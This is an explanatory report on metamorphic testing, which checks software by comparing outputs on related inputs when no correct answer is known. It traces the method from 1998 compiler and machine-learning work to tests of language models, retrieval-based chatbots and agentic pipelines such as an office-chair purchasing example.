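# Metamorphic Testing of Agentic Pipelines Without Ground Truth

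## What is metamorphic testing, and why would agentic pipelines need it?

Metamorphic testing is a way to test software when nobody knows the right output. The tester runs the program on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. The method dates from 1998, and this report covers its use on agentic pipelines. An agent is a language model that chooses actions, such as tool calls, in several steps to complete a task. An agentic pipeline is a workflow in which one or more agents, with their tools and some fixed code, turn a request into a result.

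Suppose a company wants to buy 400 office chairs and has six offers, some as PDFs and some as emails. One agent reads them and fills in a table of prices, delivery times and warranties. Ordinary code converts the currencies. A second agent looks up each supplier's delivery record in the company's database, weighs the offers against the purchasing rules and writes a one-page recommendation. It then sets the request to "awaiting approval" in the purchasing system. Each of these steps is a stage, meaning a step whose input and output a tester can record separately.

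Parts of this pipeline have definite right answers. For example, a tester can check the prices in the table against the offers. But the recommendation may not have a single right answer. If one supplier is cheaper and another delivers three weeks sooner, two competent buyers may well disagree, and even buyers who agree will write different memos. The company could ask a buyer to work through the six offers by hand and compare the results, but that would check only one purchase, and the company built the pipeline to handle hundreds.

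### The oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever software testers use to determine whether an output is correct, such as a label, a specification, a reference program or a person. The oracle problem arises when no test oracle exists or using one costs too much. The chair purchase has this problem because no document specifies the correct memo, and the only available oracle, an experienced buyer, is expensive.

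*From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) points out that language model failures can be rare and subtle, so real confidence often takes tests on millions of inputs, far more than anyone will pay people to label. Terragni adds that teams used to collect large labelled datasets to train their own models, and could test on some of that data. A team that writes instructions for a ready-made model never collects such a dataset, so it usually has no labelled data to test with.

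Agent output is also hard to check in principle. According to Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, correctness for an agent is often "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that a range of responses to the same query is acceptable. The range may depend on who is asking, since a product manager and a technical lead need different answers. A check has to accept all of these responses and still catch real errors.

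### How the method works

The standard example is testing a routine that computes sines. Suppose a programmer wants to test it at 1.234 radians. Few people know the value of sin(1.234), and another program used to look it up could also be wrong. But sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*) for every *x*, so the programmer can run the routine on both 1.234 and π − 1.234, which is about 1.9076, and compare the results. If they are 0.9438 and 0.9120, the programmer can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing which one, or what the true value is. Because computers round, the results may differ in the last digit even when the routine is correct, so the programmer has to decide how much difference to tolerate. Matching results don't prove that the routine is correct, since one that always returned twice the sine would also pass.

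Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, give the general definition. Let *f*: *X* → *Y* be the function that the system under test computes, from a set of possible inputs *X* to a set of possible outputs *Y*. A metamorphic relation ranges over *n* ≥ 2 inputs and their *n* outputs:

*R* ⊂ *X*ⁿ × *Y*ⁿ

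If the system is correct, the combination (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, *f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ)) must belong to *R*, so a set of runs that falls outside *R* is a violation. Terragni writes this as an implication, *R*ᵢ ⇒ *R*ₒ, meaning that if the inputs satisfy *R*ᵢ, the outputs must satisfy *R*ₒ. For the sine routine, *n* is 2, *R*ᵢ is *x*₂ = π − *x*₁, and *R*ₒ is *f*(*x*₁) = *f*(*x*₂).

The first *k* of the *n* inputs (1 ≤ *k* < *n*) are source inputs. The rest are follow-up inputs, which the tester makes from the source inputs by a rule called the transformation. Sometimes the transformation also uses the source outputs. For example, to test whether the winner stays the same when a losing offer is withdrawn from the chair purchase, the tester must first run the pipeline to learn which offers lost.

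In practice the method takes four steps, shown here on the chair purchase:

1. Choose a source input: the six offers in the order in which they arrived.
2. Transform it into a follow-up input: the same six offers in reverse order.
3. Run the system on both.
4. Check the relation: both memos should recommend the same supplier.

Nobody had to decide which supplier deserved the contract, and the same relation works for every later purchase with at least two offers. Terragni bases the economic case for the method on this reuse, since a relation has to be written only once and can then serve as the oracle for any number of automatically generated tests. His argument assumes that the relation is sound. If the purchasing rules said that the earliest offer wins a tie, reversing the order of arrival could rightly change the result, and the tester would report an error that the pipeline hadn't made.

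Relations come in two main kinds. An invariance relation requires the output to stay equivalent. For example, the order in which a supermarket cashier scans the goods must not affect the total. A directional relation requires the output to change in a stated way, or at least not to move in the wrong direction. Applying an "under €50" filter in an online shop, for instance, must never increase the number of search results. Some directional relations require a reversal. If a program extracts family ties from text, swapping the names in "Anna is Ben's mother" should swap parent and child in its output. Testers need relations that require a change because a pipeline can easily satisfy invariance by accident. One that always picked the supplier whose name comes first in the alphabet would pass the reordering test every time.

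### What an agentic pipeline puts out

The sine routine outputs a number, *f*(*x*), but for a pipeline the tester has to decide what counts as the output. The memo is the obvious choice, but the pipeline also leaves a trace and an end state. The trace is the record of an agent's steps, made up of its messages and its tool calls, with their arguments and results. The end state is the condition of the records or environment after the agent has finished. In the chair purchase, two runs might produce the same memo even though one looked up the suppliers' delivery records and the other made them up, and only the trace would show the difference. The memo might also be fine when the agent has set the wrong request to "awaiting approval", which would show only in the end state.

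Huo and colleagues argue that many agent failures are visible only in the trace, which they call a trajectory. They say an agent that fixes a reported problem in a software project often takes more than 40 steps, and a pipeline that processes a loan application with many documents may make hundreds of calls across several agents. A misreading in the first step can pass through all the later ones and surface only at the end, when it is hard to tell which step went wrong.

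*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical household agent that turns on the lights when a user says "It's too dark to read." Some weeks later, the supplier of the underlying model updates it without notice, and the agent now sometimes responds to the same sentence by politely asking whether the user would like the reading lamp on. Both replies are reasonable as conversation, but the end state differs because the second leaves the room dark. The developer has no automated test that would detect this change.

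Terragni names four properties of language models that make systems like these hard to test, and pipelines have all of them. Their outputs are open-ended. The memo, for example, is free text, so there is no fixed list of possible values to check it against. Many different answers are acceptable for one input. The model is also very sensitive to context, so a rephrased instruction or an extra paragraph in one offer can change the result. Finally, the model behaves randomly. Developers can turn down the temperature, which controls how freely the model departs from its most probable next word, but Zheng and colleagues note that differences in hardware and implementation can still make identical requests produce different outputs.

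Metamorphic testing helps less with randomness than with the other three problems. It works well for open-ended outputs and multiple acceptable answers because the tester no longer needs an expected output, though someone still has to judge whether two memos make the same recommendation. Many relations directly test sensitivity to context. Huo and colleagues list metamorphic testing among the useful foundations for dealing with randomness because it replaces exact equality with relations, but this argument is only partly convincing. If the pipeline sometimes recommends a different supplier on two runs with the same six offers, a different recommendation after reordering them is not yet evidence that the order mattered. The tester has to know how much the pipeline varies on its own before attributing a difference to the transformation.

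### How developers test agents now

Most existing tests avoid these difficulties by not involving the model. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 GitHub stars (users' bookmarks), as of May 2026. They reviewed the projects' code, documentation, configuration files and tests, and sorted the tests into four overlapping groups.

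| Kind of test | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional tests of ordinary code | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt-injection and other adversarial tests | 8 | 5.1% |

Prompt injection means planting instructions in a web page or file so that an agent reads and obeys them. The figures measure whether a project contains such tests, not how good the tests are. When developers do test the agent's own choices, they tend to compare them with a known answer. For example, the evaluations in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, check whether the agent picks the expected sequence of tools. This works for tasks with one sensible sequence, but someone has to write down that sequence for each task.

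Hasan and colleagues classified a sample of 759 test functions from 39 frameworks for building agents and 439 applications built on them. More than 70% of the testing effort went to deterministic parts such as tools and workflow code, probably because developers can more easily specify what those parts should do. About 5% of the tests dealt with the language model, and about 1% with prompts, the written instructions that heavily influence the model's behaviour.

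Even the code around the model is thinly tested. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined ten large agent systems, focusing on the harness, the software that gives the model its context, carries out its tool calls and enforces limits on it. In the harness code whose behaviour depends on what the model returns, existing tests ran only 44% of the lines on average. When the researchers deliberately added small faults to this code, the test suites caught 33.6% of them on average, ranging from under 4% in RD-Agent, a system for automating data-driven research, to 71% in the coding agent Kimi Code.

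About 38% of all the seeded faults went undetected because no test ran the code containing them, and more test cases might have reached those. Another 26% were in code that the tests did run, but the tests still passed. Running more code does little to catch these faults. The tests needed a better way to recognise a wrong result, which is the oracle problem again, here in ordinary program code.

All ten systems made heavy use of mocks, scripted stand-ins for the real model that return prepared answers. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends using mocks to make runs reproducible, recording the runs as traces and checking the traces automatically. Such tests are easy to repeat and good at finding bugs in the harness. They cannot show what the real model would do with six offers in a different order, because the developer has written the model's answer in advance.

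A person is often still the last check on the model's own judgement. *Measuring Agents in Production* draws on 20 interview-based case studies and a survey of 86 practitioners with deployed systems, and reports that 68% of production agents take at most ten steps before a human intervenes. Human review is a workable oracle as long as there are few runs and each one is short.

Neither Dai and colleagues nor Xiong and colleagues report any relation-based tests. For Xiong and colleagues, this is little evidence that there were none, because they measured how much code the tests exercised and how many faults they caught, but did not sort the tests by method. Dai and colleagues did sort theirs, but into groups so broad that the evaluations could include a few relation-based checks. Hasan and colleagues provide better evidence because they used a finer classification, with ten testing patterns,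 none of which compares the outputs of related inputs. The closest is parameterised testing, found in more than a quarter of the sampled tests, which runs one test on many inputs but judges each result on its own. Some developers may still be using metamorphic relations on their agents, since a sample of 759 could miss a practice found in one test out of a thousand, but it is not yet common.

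## What did it achieve in ordinary software and early machine learning?

Metamorphic testing is rare in agent projects, but testers have used it since 1998 to find faults in compilers, databases, scientific programs and machine learning libraries. From about 2017 researchers also applied it to trained models. Violations in trained models, unlike those in the earlier cases, often didn't mean that the code was wrong.

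### From "non-testable programs" to a method, 1982–1998

In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker published *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, about software for which no usable oracle exists. Weyuker observed that many such programs were "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". For example, nobody can check by hand whether a program has found the shortest route through a network of 100,000 roads. One remedy was to have other programmers write a second version and compare the results. But this is expensive, and John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed in 1986 that programmers who work separately make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance.

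Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, cited Weyuker but presented their method mainly as a way to generate more tests. They objected that testers learned nothing further from a test once the program had passed it. They advised testers to assume that the program still has a fault, consider which faults are typical of such programs, and use the old input and output to build new tests that would expose those faults.

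Their first example is a program that looks up a number in a sorted list by checking the middle entry and then searching whichever half must contain the number. The program has a fault that makes it skip one entry too many whenever it moves to the upper half. Searching for 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 doesn't reveal the fault, because the program correctly finds it at position 6. But if 25 is at position 6, its neighbours 18 and 40 must be at positions 5 and 7, and when the tester searches for them, the program reports that neither is in the list.

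Here the tester knows the right answers to the new tests. The shortest-route example is closer to how people use the method today. If every road can be used in both directions, the shortest route from *a* to *c* is as long as the one from *c* to *a*, so a tester can compare the two lengths without knowing what either should be. If the tester splits the route at a point along it, the lengths of the two parts must also add up to the length of the whole route. The paper describes a program that kept the latest distance it had calculated to each point, even when an earlier one was shorter, and shows that these follow-up tests expose the fault.

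Relations can also help when an oracle exists. In another of the report's examples, a program correctly solved a system of linear equations, and the solution could be checked by substituting it back into the equations. When the tester swapped two of the equations, which cannot affect the solution, the program reported that no solution existed.

Chen, Cheung and Yiu also wanted testing to continue after release, using real users' inputs, as long as the extra tests didn't modify the production database. Murphy (2008), in *Using Metamorphic Testing at Runtime to Detect Defects in Applications*, planned tools that would do this without users noticing. Keeping the database unmodified is easy when testing a program that only calculates, but harder with an agent whose job includes changing purchase requests.

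### Testing compilers

A compiler translates source code into machine code. Many different translations of the same program are correct, so a tester can't simply compare the machine code with an expected version. In 2014 Vu Le and colleagues published a way around this for GCC and LLVM, two widely used compilers for the language C. Suppose a small test program reads a number and prints its double, but does some extra calculations first if the number is above 100. The test then has four steps:

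1. Compile the program, run it on the number 7 and record which statements run. It prints 14, and the extra calculations don't run.
2. Delete some of the statements that didn't run. The new program may behave differently on 200, but it must still behave the same on 7.
3. Compile the new program and run it on 7.
4. Compare the outputs. If they differ, the compiler has mistranslated at least one of the two programs.

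Deleting code that never runs can reveal compiler bugs because the compiler translates and optimizes the whole program before it receives the input, 7. Whether it can safely skip a repeated calculation, for example, depends on the surrounding code, including parts that a particular input never reaches. When those parts are deleted, the compiler makes different optimization choices, and a wrong one can change the output.

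The relation applies only to test programs that avoid operations whose results C leaves undefined, such as reading a variable before storing a value in it. If a program uses such an operation, two correct translations may print different things, and the tester would report a false alarm.

According to the 2018 survey *Metamorphic Testing* by Chen, Kuo and colleagues, which has the same main title as the 1998 report, the technique found over 100 faults in GCC and LLVM. Other researchers only later pointed out that it was a form of metamorphic testing. An earlier team that deliberately used metamorphic testing on compilers found just two faults, one in GCC and one in a compiler called UCC. Chen, Kuo and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of metamorphic relation, which is plausible, but the two teams may also have run very different numbers of tests.

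Le's original tool, Orion, only deletes unexecuted statements. *Structural Mutation Based Differential Testing for FPGA Logic Synthesis Compilers* (2025) describes two successors: Athena, which also inserts code into the parts that don't run, and Hermes, which can change code that does run while keeping the program equivalent. The same paper reports that metamorphic testing has found over 1,000 compiler bugs. The approach still works on compilers tested this heavily. *Compiler Optimization Testing Based on Optimization-Guided Equivalence Transformations* (2025) reports five more bugs in GCC and LLVM, found by rewriting loops in ways that compilers themselves use to speed up programs.

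These relations seem to work because they make the compiler do something different while the right result stays the same. *Metamorphic Coverage* (2025) supports this explanation by measuring the code that differs between the source run and the follow-up run. For 50 of 64 bugs that metamorphic methods had found, this code overlapped with the place where developers later fixed the bug. When the researchers used the measure to guide database system testing, they found 41% more bugs than with ordinary code coverage, which counts all the code the tests run.

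### How widely the method spread

Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, reviewed 119 papers from 1998 to 2015 and found more than 12 areas of application, from web services to computer graphics. Of these papers, 86 dated from 2009 or later. In one of the survey's examples, adding a word to a search engine query should never increase the number of results. On Google, a search for "metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million results, while "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380. The relation held, but a violation would have been hard to interpret. Google gives the larger figure only as an estimate, so more results for the longer query might have meant a poor estimate rather than missing pages.

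According to Chen, Kuo and colleagues, the 2016 survey counted about 295 faults that metamorphic testing had found in real software. Three of them were in the Siemens suite, seven small programs that researchers had used for two decades to compare testing methods, and all the other methods had missed them. In bioinformatics, a very simple relation exposed a fault in a program that analyses gene networks. Testers added a connection with a weight of zero, which should have made no difference, but the output changed.

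Biologists also process data in pipelines of several programs. *Scalability and Validation of Big Data Bioinformatics Software* gives a relation for a pipeline that estimates how active each gene is by counting RNA fragments. If the tester duplicates one gene's fragments in the input, the count for that gene should rise. Industry also adopted the method, and Terragni lists Meta, NASA and Google among its users.

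Liu, Kuo and colleagues studied six programs in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* and found that, on average, three to six sufficiently different relations revealed at least 90% of the faults that an oracle could reveal. Chen, Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that most experiments of this sort used small or medium-sized programs or covered a single field. Much of the early evidence also comes from the method's advocates. T. Y. Chen, who co-wrote the 1998 report, was an author of 44 of the 119 papers. The compiler results are more persuasive in this respect because Le's team had no stake in metamorphic testing.

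### The first tests of machine learning programs

Machine learning programs fit Weyuker's description well. A classifier learns from examples, each with feature values and a label, and then predicts the labels of new cases. If people already knew those labels, they wouldn't need the classifier. *Properties of Machine Learning Applications for Use in Metamorphic Testing* (2008), by Murphy, Kaiser and colleagues, sorted relations for such programs into six kinds: adding a constant to the numbers, multiplying them by a constant, permuting the order of the data, reversing it, removing some data and adding some.

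Whether a relation must hold depends on the algorithm. One relation is that reordering the training examples should not change the prediction for a new case. The *k*-nearest-neighbours algorithm predicts the most common label among the *k* training examples closest to the new case. The distances don't depend on the order of the examples, so the relation must hold except when there is a tie. Naive Bayes, in its usual form for numerical data, picks the most probable label using how common each label is and the mean and spread of each feature for that label. These quantities don't depend on the order either, apart from tiny rounding differences. But the relation need not hold exactly for a neural network trained on small batches of examples, because each batch changes the network that the next batch adjusts.

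The second relation concerns an affine change, which means multiplying by one constant and adding another. The tester replaces every feature value *x*, in the training examples and in the new case, with *ax* + *b*, where *a* is not zero. If all the features are temperatures, converting them from Celsius to Fahrenheit is such a change, with *a* = 1.8 and *b* = 32. The prediction should stay the same. For *k*-nearest neighbours the proof takes one line. If *s* is a training example, *t* is the new case and *j* runs over the features, the new distance between them is

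√Σ((*as*ⱼ + *b*) − (*at*ⱼ + *b*))² = |*a*| · √Σ(*s*ⱼ − *t*ⱼ)²

Every distance changes by the same factor, so the same examples stay closest. The relation must also hold for naive Bayes, because the means and spreads change along with the data. A temperature 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in Celsius is still 1.5 standard deviations above it in Fahrenheit.

*Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing* (Xie, Ho and colleagues, 2010) examined eleven relations for these two algorithms, including the affine one. In each of the five shown below, the prediction should stay the same or, if the tester permutes the labels, change to the corresponding label.

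| Change to the data | *k*-nearest neighbours | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Same affine change to all feature values | Must hold | Must hold |
| Reorder the features | Must hold | Must hold |
| Permute the labels | Can fail in a tie | Must hold |
| Add the new case, with its predicted label, to the training examples | Must hold | Not proved |
| Remove all examples of a label that wasn't predicted | Can fail if *k* > 1 | Must hold |

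The last row shows how easily an intuitive relation can be wrong. Suppose *k* is 7 and the nearest examples have the labels A, A, A, B, B, C and C, so the prediction is A. If the tester removes every example of C, two new neighbours replace them. If both are B, the prediction changes to B by four votes to three, even though the program is working correctly.

The affine relation is also easy to overstate. Xie and colleagues first define it for any subset of the features, but their proof for *k*-nearest neighbours covers only the case where all features change together. If the tester converts just one feature from metres to millimetres, that feature will dominate the distances, and a correct program may well make a different prediction.

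### What the relations found in Weka

Xie and colleagues then tested both algorithms in version 3.5.7 of Weka, a popular open-source machine learning package, using randomly generated data. The *k*-nearest-neighbours program violated none of the relations that must hold for it. The naive Bayes program violated several, and the researchers traced the violations to three causes.

The first was a loss of precision. Weka rounded every value of a feature to a multiple of the average gap between that feature's neighbouring values. For the values 2, 5, 7, 7 and 10, the gap is 2.67, so 5 becomes 5.33 and 7 becomes 8. If the tester adds 2 to every value, the gap stays the same, but the original 5 and 7 are now 7 and 9, which both round to 8. Weka then treats them as equal, so an affine change such as this one can alter the prediction.

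The second was that Weka added one to every label's count when it estimated how common each label was, so a label with no training examples still had some probability. With eight examples and six possible labels, such a label got 1/14, or about 7%, and Weka sometimes predicted a label that was not in the training data. The third was that Weka broke ties by taking the first label in the list, so permuting the labels could change the prediction.

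Only the loss of precision is clearly a fault. Adding one to every count is a standard technique that programmers use deliberately, so that a zero count doesn't rule a label out completely, and Xie and colleagues recommend keeping it as an option. They also found the same tie-breaking rule in Weka's *k*-nearest-neighbours program but didn't call it a defect there, reasoning that the program has to choose somehow. So even a relation that follows from an algorithm's definition depends on which version of the definition the tester has in mind.

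The researchers seeded 24 faults in the *k*-nearest-neighbours program and 26 in the naive Bayes program to measure how many the relations could catch. The relations exposed 19 (79%) and 20 (77%) of them, respectively. The paper reports about 90% for each program because it leaves out seven faults that the chosen tests could not have triggered. The lower figures are a better guide for a tester, who also wants to know about faults that the tests don't reach. No single relation was enough; for example, the affine relation caught 18 of the naive Bayes faults but none in the *k*-nearest-neighbours program.

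Machine learning developers usually rely instead on accuracy, measured on labelled examples held out of training. The experiment showed that accuracy can miss faults. One seeded fault made the program calculate distances from the last feature alone. On data with clearly separated classes, this raised the error rate only from 0.06% to 1.55%, which few developers would find suspicious. But reordering the features changed the prediction in about 8% of the test pairs, because a different feature was now last. Five of the seeded naive Bayes faults didn't raise the error rate on this data at all.

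### Models that drive, translate and read, 2017–2020

Researchers next turned from the programs that train models to the trained models themselves. *DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2018) tested three neural networks from a public Udacity competition that predicted a car's steering angle from camera images. The researchers changed the brightness and contrast of the images, shifted, rotated and blurred them, and added artificial fog and rain. The predicted angle should have stayed nearly the same, but they found thousands of cases where it didn't.

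Steering has no single correct angle, so the researchers had to allow some difference. They reported an error only if the squared difference between the network's angle on the changed image and the human driver's angle exceeded a chosen multiple of the network's average squared error on the original images. This reduced false alarms, but it required the human driver's angles as labels.

Artificial fog and rain can look unconvincing, and a network might fail on such images but work correctly in real weather. *DeepRoad* (Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other to produce realistic images, to turn clear scenes into snowy and rainy ones. It found thousands of inconsistencies in three networks from the Udacity competition. The number depends on how large a change in steering angle counts as an inconsistency.

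*Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (He, Meister and Su, 2020) replaced one word in an English sentence with a similar word and compared the grammatical structures of the two Chinese translations. If the structures differed too much, it reported a suspected error. Starting with 200 sentences, it found 64 problems in Google Translate and 70 in Bing Microsoft Translator. About 70% of the reports pointed to a real translation error. The rest were false alarms, which are hard to avoid because even a small change in an English sentence can require a different structure in Chinese.

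*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought such tests together in CheckList, a method and tool for testing language systems. CheckList includes invariance tests and directional tests as well as tests with known answers. The researchers tested several systems, including Google's commercial service for sentiment analysis, which rates how positive or negative a text is. In one invariance test, they replaced place names in tweets to airlines, for instance Chicago with Dallas, which should not affect the rating. The service failed on 20.8% of these cases. In a directional test, they added a clearly negative sentence, such as "You are lame", which should not make the rating more positive. The service failed on 34.6%. In a separate experiment, developers who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those who didn't and found almost three times as many bugs.

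All these systems are long out of date, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models, including the large language models that researchers tested later. Researchers still commonly build relations the way these tests did, by changing an irrelevant detail or adding something that should push the result in a known direction.

### Relations that follow from a definition and relations that state an expectation

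Chen, Kuo and colleagues define a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of an algorithm, one that can be logically deduced from the algorithm itself. The relations for compilers and *k*-nearest neighbours fit this definition. Two programs that do the same thing on the number 7 must still do so after compilation, because a compiler must preserve a program's behaviour. If such a relation fails when its preconditions are met, the code must contain an error.

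People expect the steering angle to stay about the same in rain because rain doesn't move the road, but nothing in the definition of a neural network implies this. The network computes whatever function its training has produced. A violation may therefore reveal a limit of the model, such as too little training on rainy scenes, even if the code has no bugs. The expectation may also be wrong, since a careful driver may steer differently when snow hides the edge of the road.

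Xie and colleagues had already allowed for such cases. They used the necessary relations to verify that a program implements its algorithm correctly, and the others to validate that the algorithm does what its users need. Validation failures can be just as serious, since a car that leaves the road in fog is dangerous even if its code is correct, but they are harder to fix. Terragni notes that a failed test in conventional software points to a place in the code, while the cause of a language model's failure may lie in billions of parameters, and fixing it may require further training.

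The chair purchase from the introduction involves both kinds of relation. If the tester doubles every price in an offer, the currency conversion code must return doubled prices, and this follows from arithmetic. The reordering relation depends on the purchasing rules and what the company wants, so someone who knows both has to confirm it.

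## What has it found in single language models?

CheckList and similar tools tested models built for one task. Researchers now run the same kind of test on large language models, which handle many tasks and take their instructions from a prompt. The broadest study, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), collected the relations that other researchers had used and tried a selection of them on three models.

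### From 191 relations to a tool

Cho and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers from 1998 to mid-2024 and found 1,024. Only 44 tested a system that works with natural language and also stated the relations they used. All 44 were published in 2018 or later. Together they contained 191 different relations for 24 tasks, from translation to plagiarism detection.

Most of these are invariance relations, which require the output to stay the same when the tester paraphrases a text, adds typing errors or appends an irrelevant sentence. The next most common kind requires the output to change, for example after the tester adds a negation. For some tasks, the number of relations overstates how well the task has been studied. For example, 20 of the 32 relations for sentiment analysis come from a single paper.

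Cho and colleagues implemented 36 of the relations in a tool called LLMorph. Ordinary code makes the simple changes, such as adding typing errors, and a language model makes the harder ones, such as paraphrasing. The task prompt stays the same in both runs, and only the input text changes.

*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), a shorter paper about the tool, shows one violated pair in full. GPT-4o had to answer a question using only a given passage, or write "unknown" if it couldn't. The passage was "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque", and the question, which lacks a verb, was "What geological features formed by glaciers?" LLMorph made the follow-up input by adding random spaces, which should not affect the answer. GPT-4o answered "unknown" to the source input and "cirque" to the follow-up, so the tool reported a violation.

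The paper's answer, "unknown", is right because the model had to rely on the passage alone, and the passage doesn't mention that glaciers carve out cirques. The violation is therefore a real error. But the paper justifies the answer with a mistaken claim, that cirques form glaciers and not the other way round.

### How often the models violated the relations

The main experiment covered four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and naming the relationship between two people or things in a text. For each task, the researchers drew 1,000 examples from a public dataset and ran them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Nous Hermes 2, an open model that also wrote the paraphrases. This produced 561,267 test groups, each containing a source input and its follow-up inputs.

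On average, the models violated the relations in 18% of the groups. GPT-4 did best with 14%, and Hermes 2 did worst with 21%. The GPT-4 version dates from November 2023 and the other two models from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to how often current models fail. The models had probably seen the public datasets during training. Cho and colleagues noticed that the models sometimes answered suspiciously well when the follow-up text was badly garbled. The same models might have done worse on a company's private documents.

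Violation rates varied much more between relations than between models. Under one relation, if sentence A implies B and B implies C, then A must not contradict C. The models almost never violated it, but it is easy to satisfy because it rules out only one of three possible verdicts. By contrast, they violated the name-swapping relation for one-way ties, such as parent and child, in 80% of the groups. The paper's introduction lists this relation among those with few false alarms, but the results section suggests that the tool may have rejected valid answers for it, so the true error rate is uncertain.

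The datasets have labels, so the researchers could also check whether each source answer was right. The table gives shares of all test groups, which add up to 101% because of rounding.

| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

In 11% of the groups, the models violated the relation even though the source answer was right. A test that used only the source input and its label would have found nothing wrong in these groups. The paper's introduction describes this as 11% of failures, but it is 11% of all groups, or about half of the violations. Some of these violations are false alarms. The comparison is also a little unfair to labelled testing. Under an invariance relation, the source label is also the right answer to the follow-up input, so a tester with the label could check both answers against it.

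The 27% of groups where the source answer was wrong but the relation held are more worrying for a tester without labels. According to Cho and colleagues, this often happened because the model made a similar mistake on the follow-up input. Comparing the two answers cannot reveal such a consistent error. When the source answer was wrong, the models violated the relation in only about a quarter of groups (10 out of 37), and in about one in eight for question answering.

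### How many violations were real errors

Cho and colleagues reviewed 967 violations by hand and found that 62% were real errors and 38% were false alarms. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. The researchers took three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, however often that combination failed, so the 62% is an average over combinations, and the share of real errors among all violations could be higher or lower. These figures come from the results section. The introduction instead gives the number of reviewed violations as 937 and reports an "average true positive (FP) rate of around 60%", which could refer to either real errors or false alarms.

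The most common cause was a faulty transformation. In one case, the tool misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile, which made it unreasonable to expect the same answer. In other cases, the answer was supposed to change, but the tool altered the text too little.

Comparing the outputs also caused false alarms. LLMorph calculates how similar two answers are in meaning, and it often failed to match "unknown" with a different phrase for the same thing. This accounted for 31% of the false alarms in question answering. When the task was to name relationships, 24% of the false alarms arose because more than one answer was right. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I. Only one of the reviewed violations came from a metamorphic relation that made no sense for its input.

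Cho and colleagues' false alarm rate is on the high side, though they call it comparable to those in earlier work on language systems. In 11 of the 15 earlier results they list, the highest reported rate was below 38%.

To see how many violations were due to chance, the researchers reran all 99,099 violated groups nine times. Of these, 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs, and 28% failed in all ten. The researchers conclude that randomness is not a major concern, but 38% of the violations appeared in half of the runs or fewer. Repetition also does little to remove false alarms caused by faulty transformations, because the bad follow-up input stays the same, and 46% of these false alarms recurred in every run.

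### Checking an answer against retrieved documents

A tester can catch some consistent errors by comparing the answer with a source text. This is possible in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system looks up passages in a collection of documents and gives them to the model with the question. *MetaRAG* (Sok, Luz and Haddam, 2025) uses these passages to detect hallucinations, which here means statements that the passages don't support.

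Their tool, also called MetaRAG, first has a language model split the answer into single facts. For each fact, a model then writes *N* synonymous variants, which mean the same, and *N* antonymous variants, which state the opposite. Finally, a model acting as verifier decides whether the retrieved passages support each variant. If the original fact is well supported, the passages should support the synonymous variants and contradict the antonymous ones. The tool gives each verdict a penalty *p*:

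| Do the passages support the variant? | Synonymous variant | Antonymous variant |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Not sure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No, they contradict it | 1 | 0 |

The score of a fact is its average penalty, and the score of the whole answer is the highest score among its *M* facts:

*S*ᵢ = (1/2*N*) · (Σ *p*(synonymous) + Σ *p*(antonymous))

*H* = max(*S*₁, …, *S*ₘ)

Taking the maximum prevents many correct facts from masking an invented one. Suppose a chatbot says that ibuprofen is safe throughout pregnancy, but the retrieved passage warns against it in the third trimester. With *N* = 2, the passage contradicts both synonymous variants, which adds 2 to the total. It supports the variant "Ibuprofen is not safe throughout pregnancy", which adds 1. The verifier may label "Ibuprofen is unsafe during pregnancy" uncertain, since the passage covers only the last three months, and that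 adds 0.5. The fact scores 3.5/4 = 0.875, above the threshold of 0.5 that Sok and colleagues used.

If the passages don't mention a claim at all, the verifier should answer "not sure" every time, so the claim scores exactly 0.5, which is the threshold. The paper leaves unclear whether the tool reports such a claim, because it says in one place that a score must exceed the threshold and in another that it only has to reach it.

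Sok and colleagues tested MetaRAG on 67 chatbot answers based on 23 internal company documents. Human annotators had found hallucinations in 31 of the answers. The researchers tried 26 configurations, all using GPT-4.1 models and some also using Claude Sonnet 4. These models date from 2025 and have since been superseded. The best configuration caught all 31 hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 4 of the other 36, for an F1 score of 0.939 out of 1. F1 combines the share of hallucinated answers caught with the share of flagged answers that were hallucinated. The same configuration averaged 0.911 over five repetitions.

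This is promising but limited evidence. The configuration that did best out of 26 on the 67 answers will probably do less well on new ones, and the researchers had edited some of the answers to add or remove unsupported details. They compared versions of MetaRAG only with each other, so the experiment doesn't show how much checking variants of each fact improves on the simpler method of asking the verifier about the original fact.

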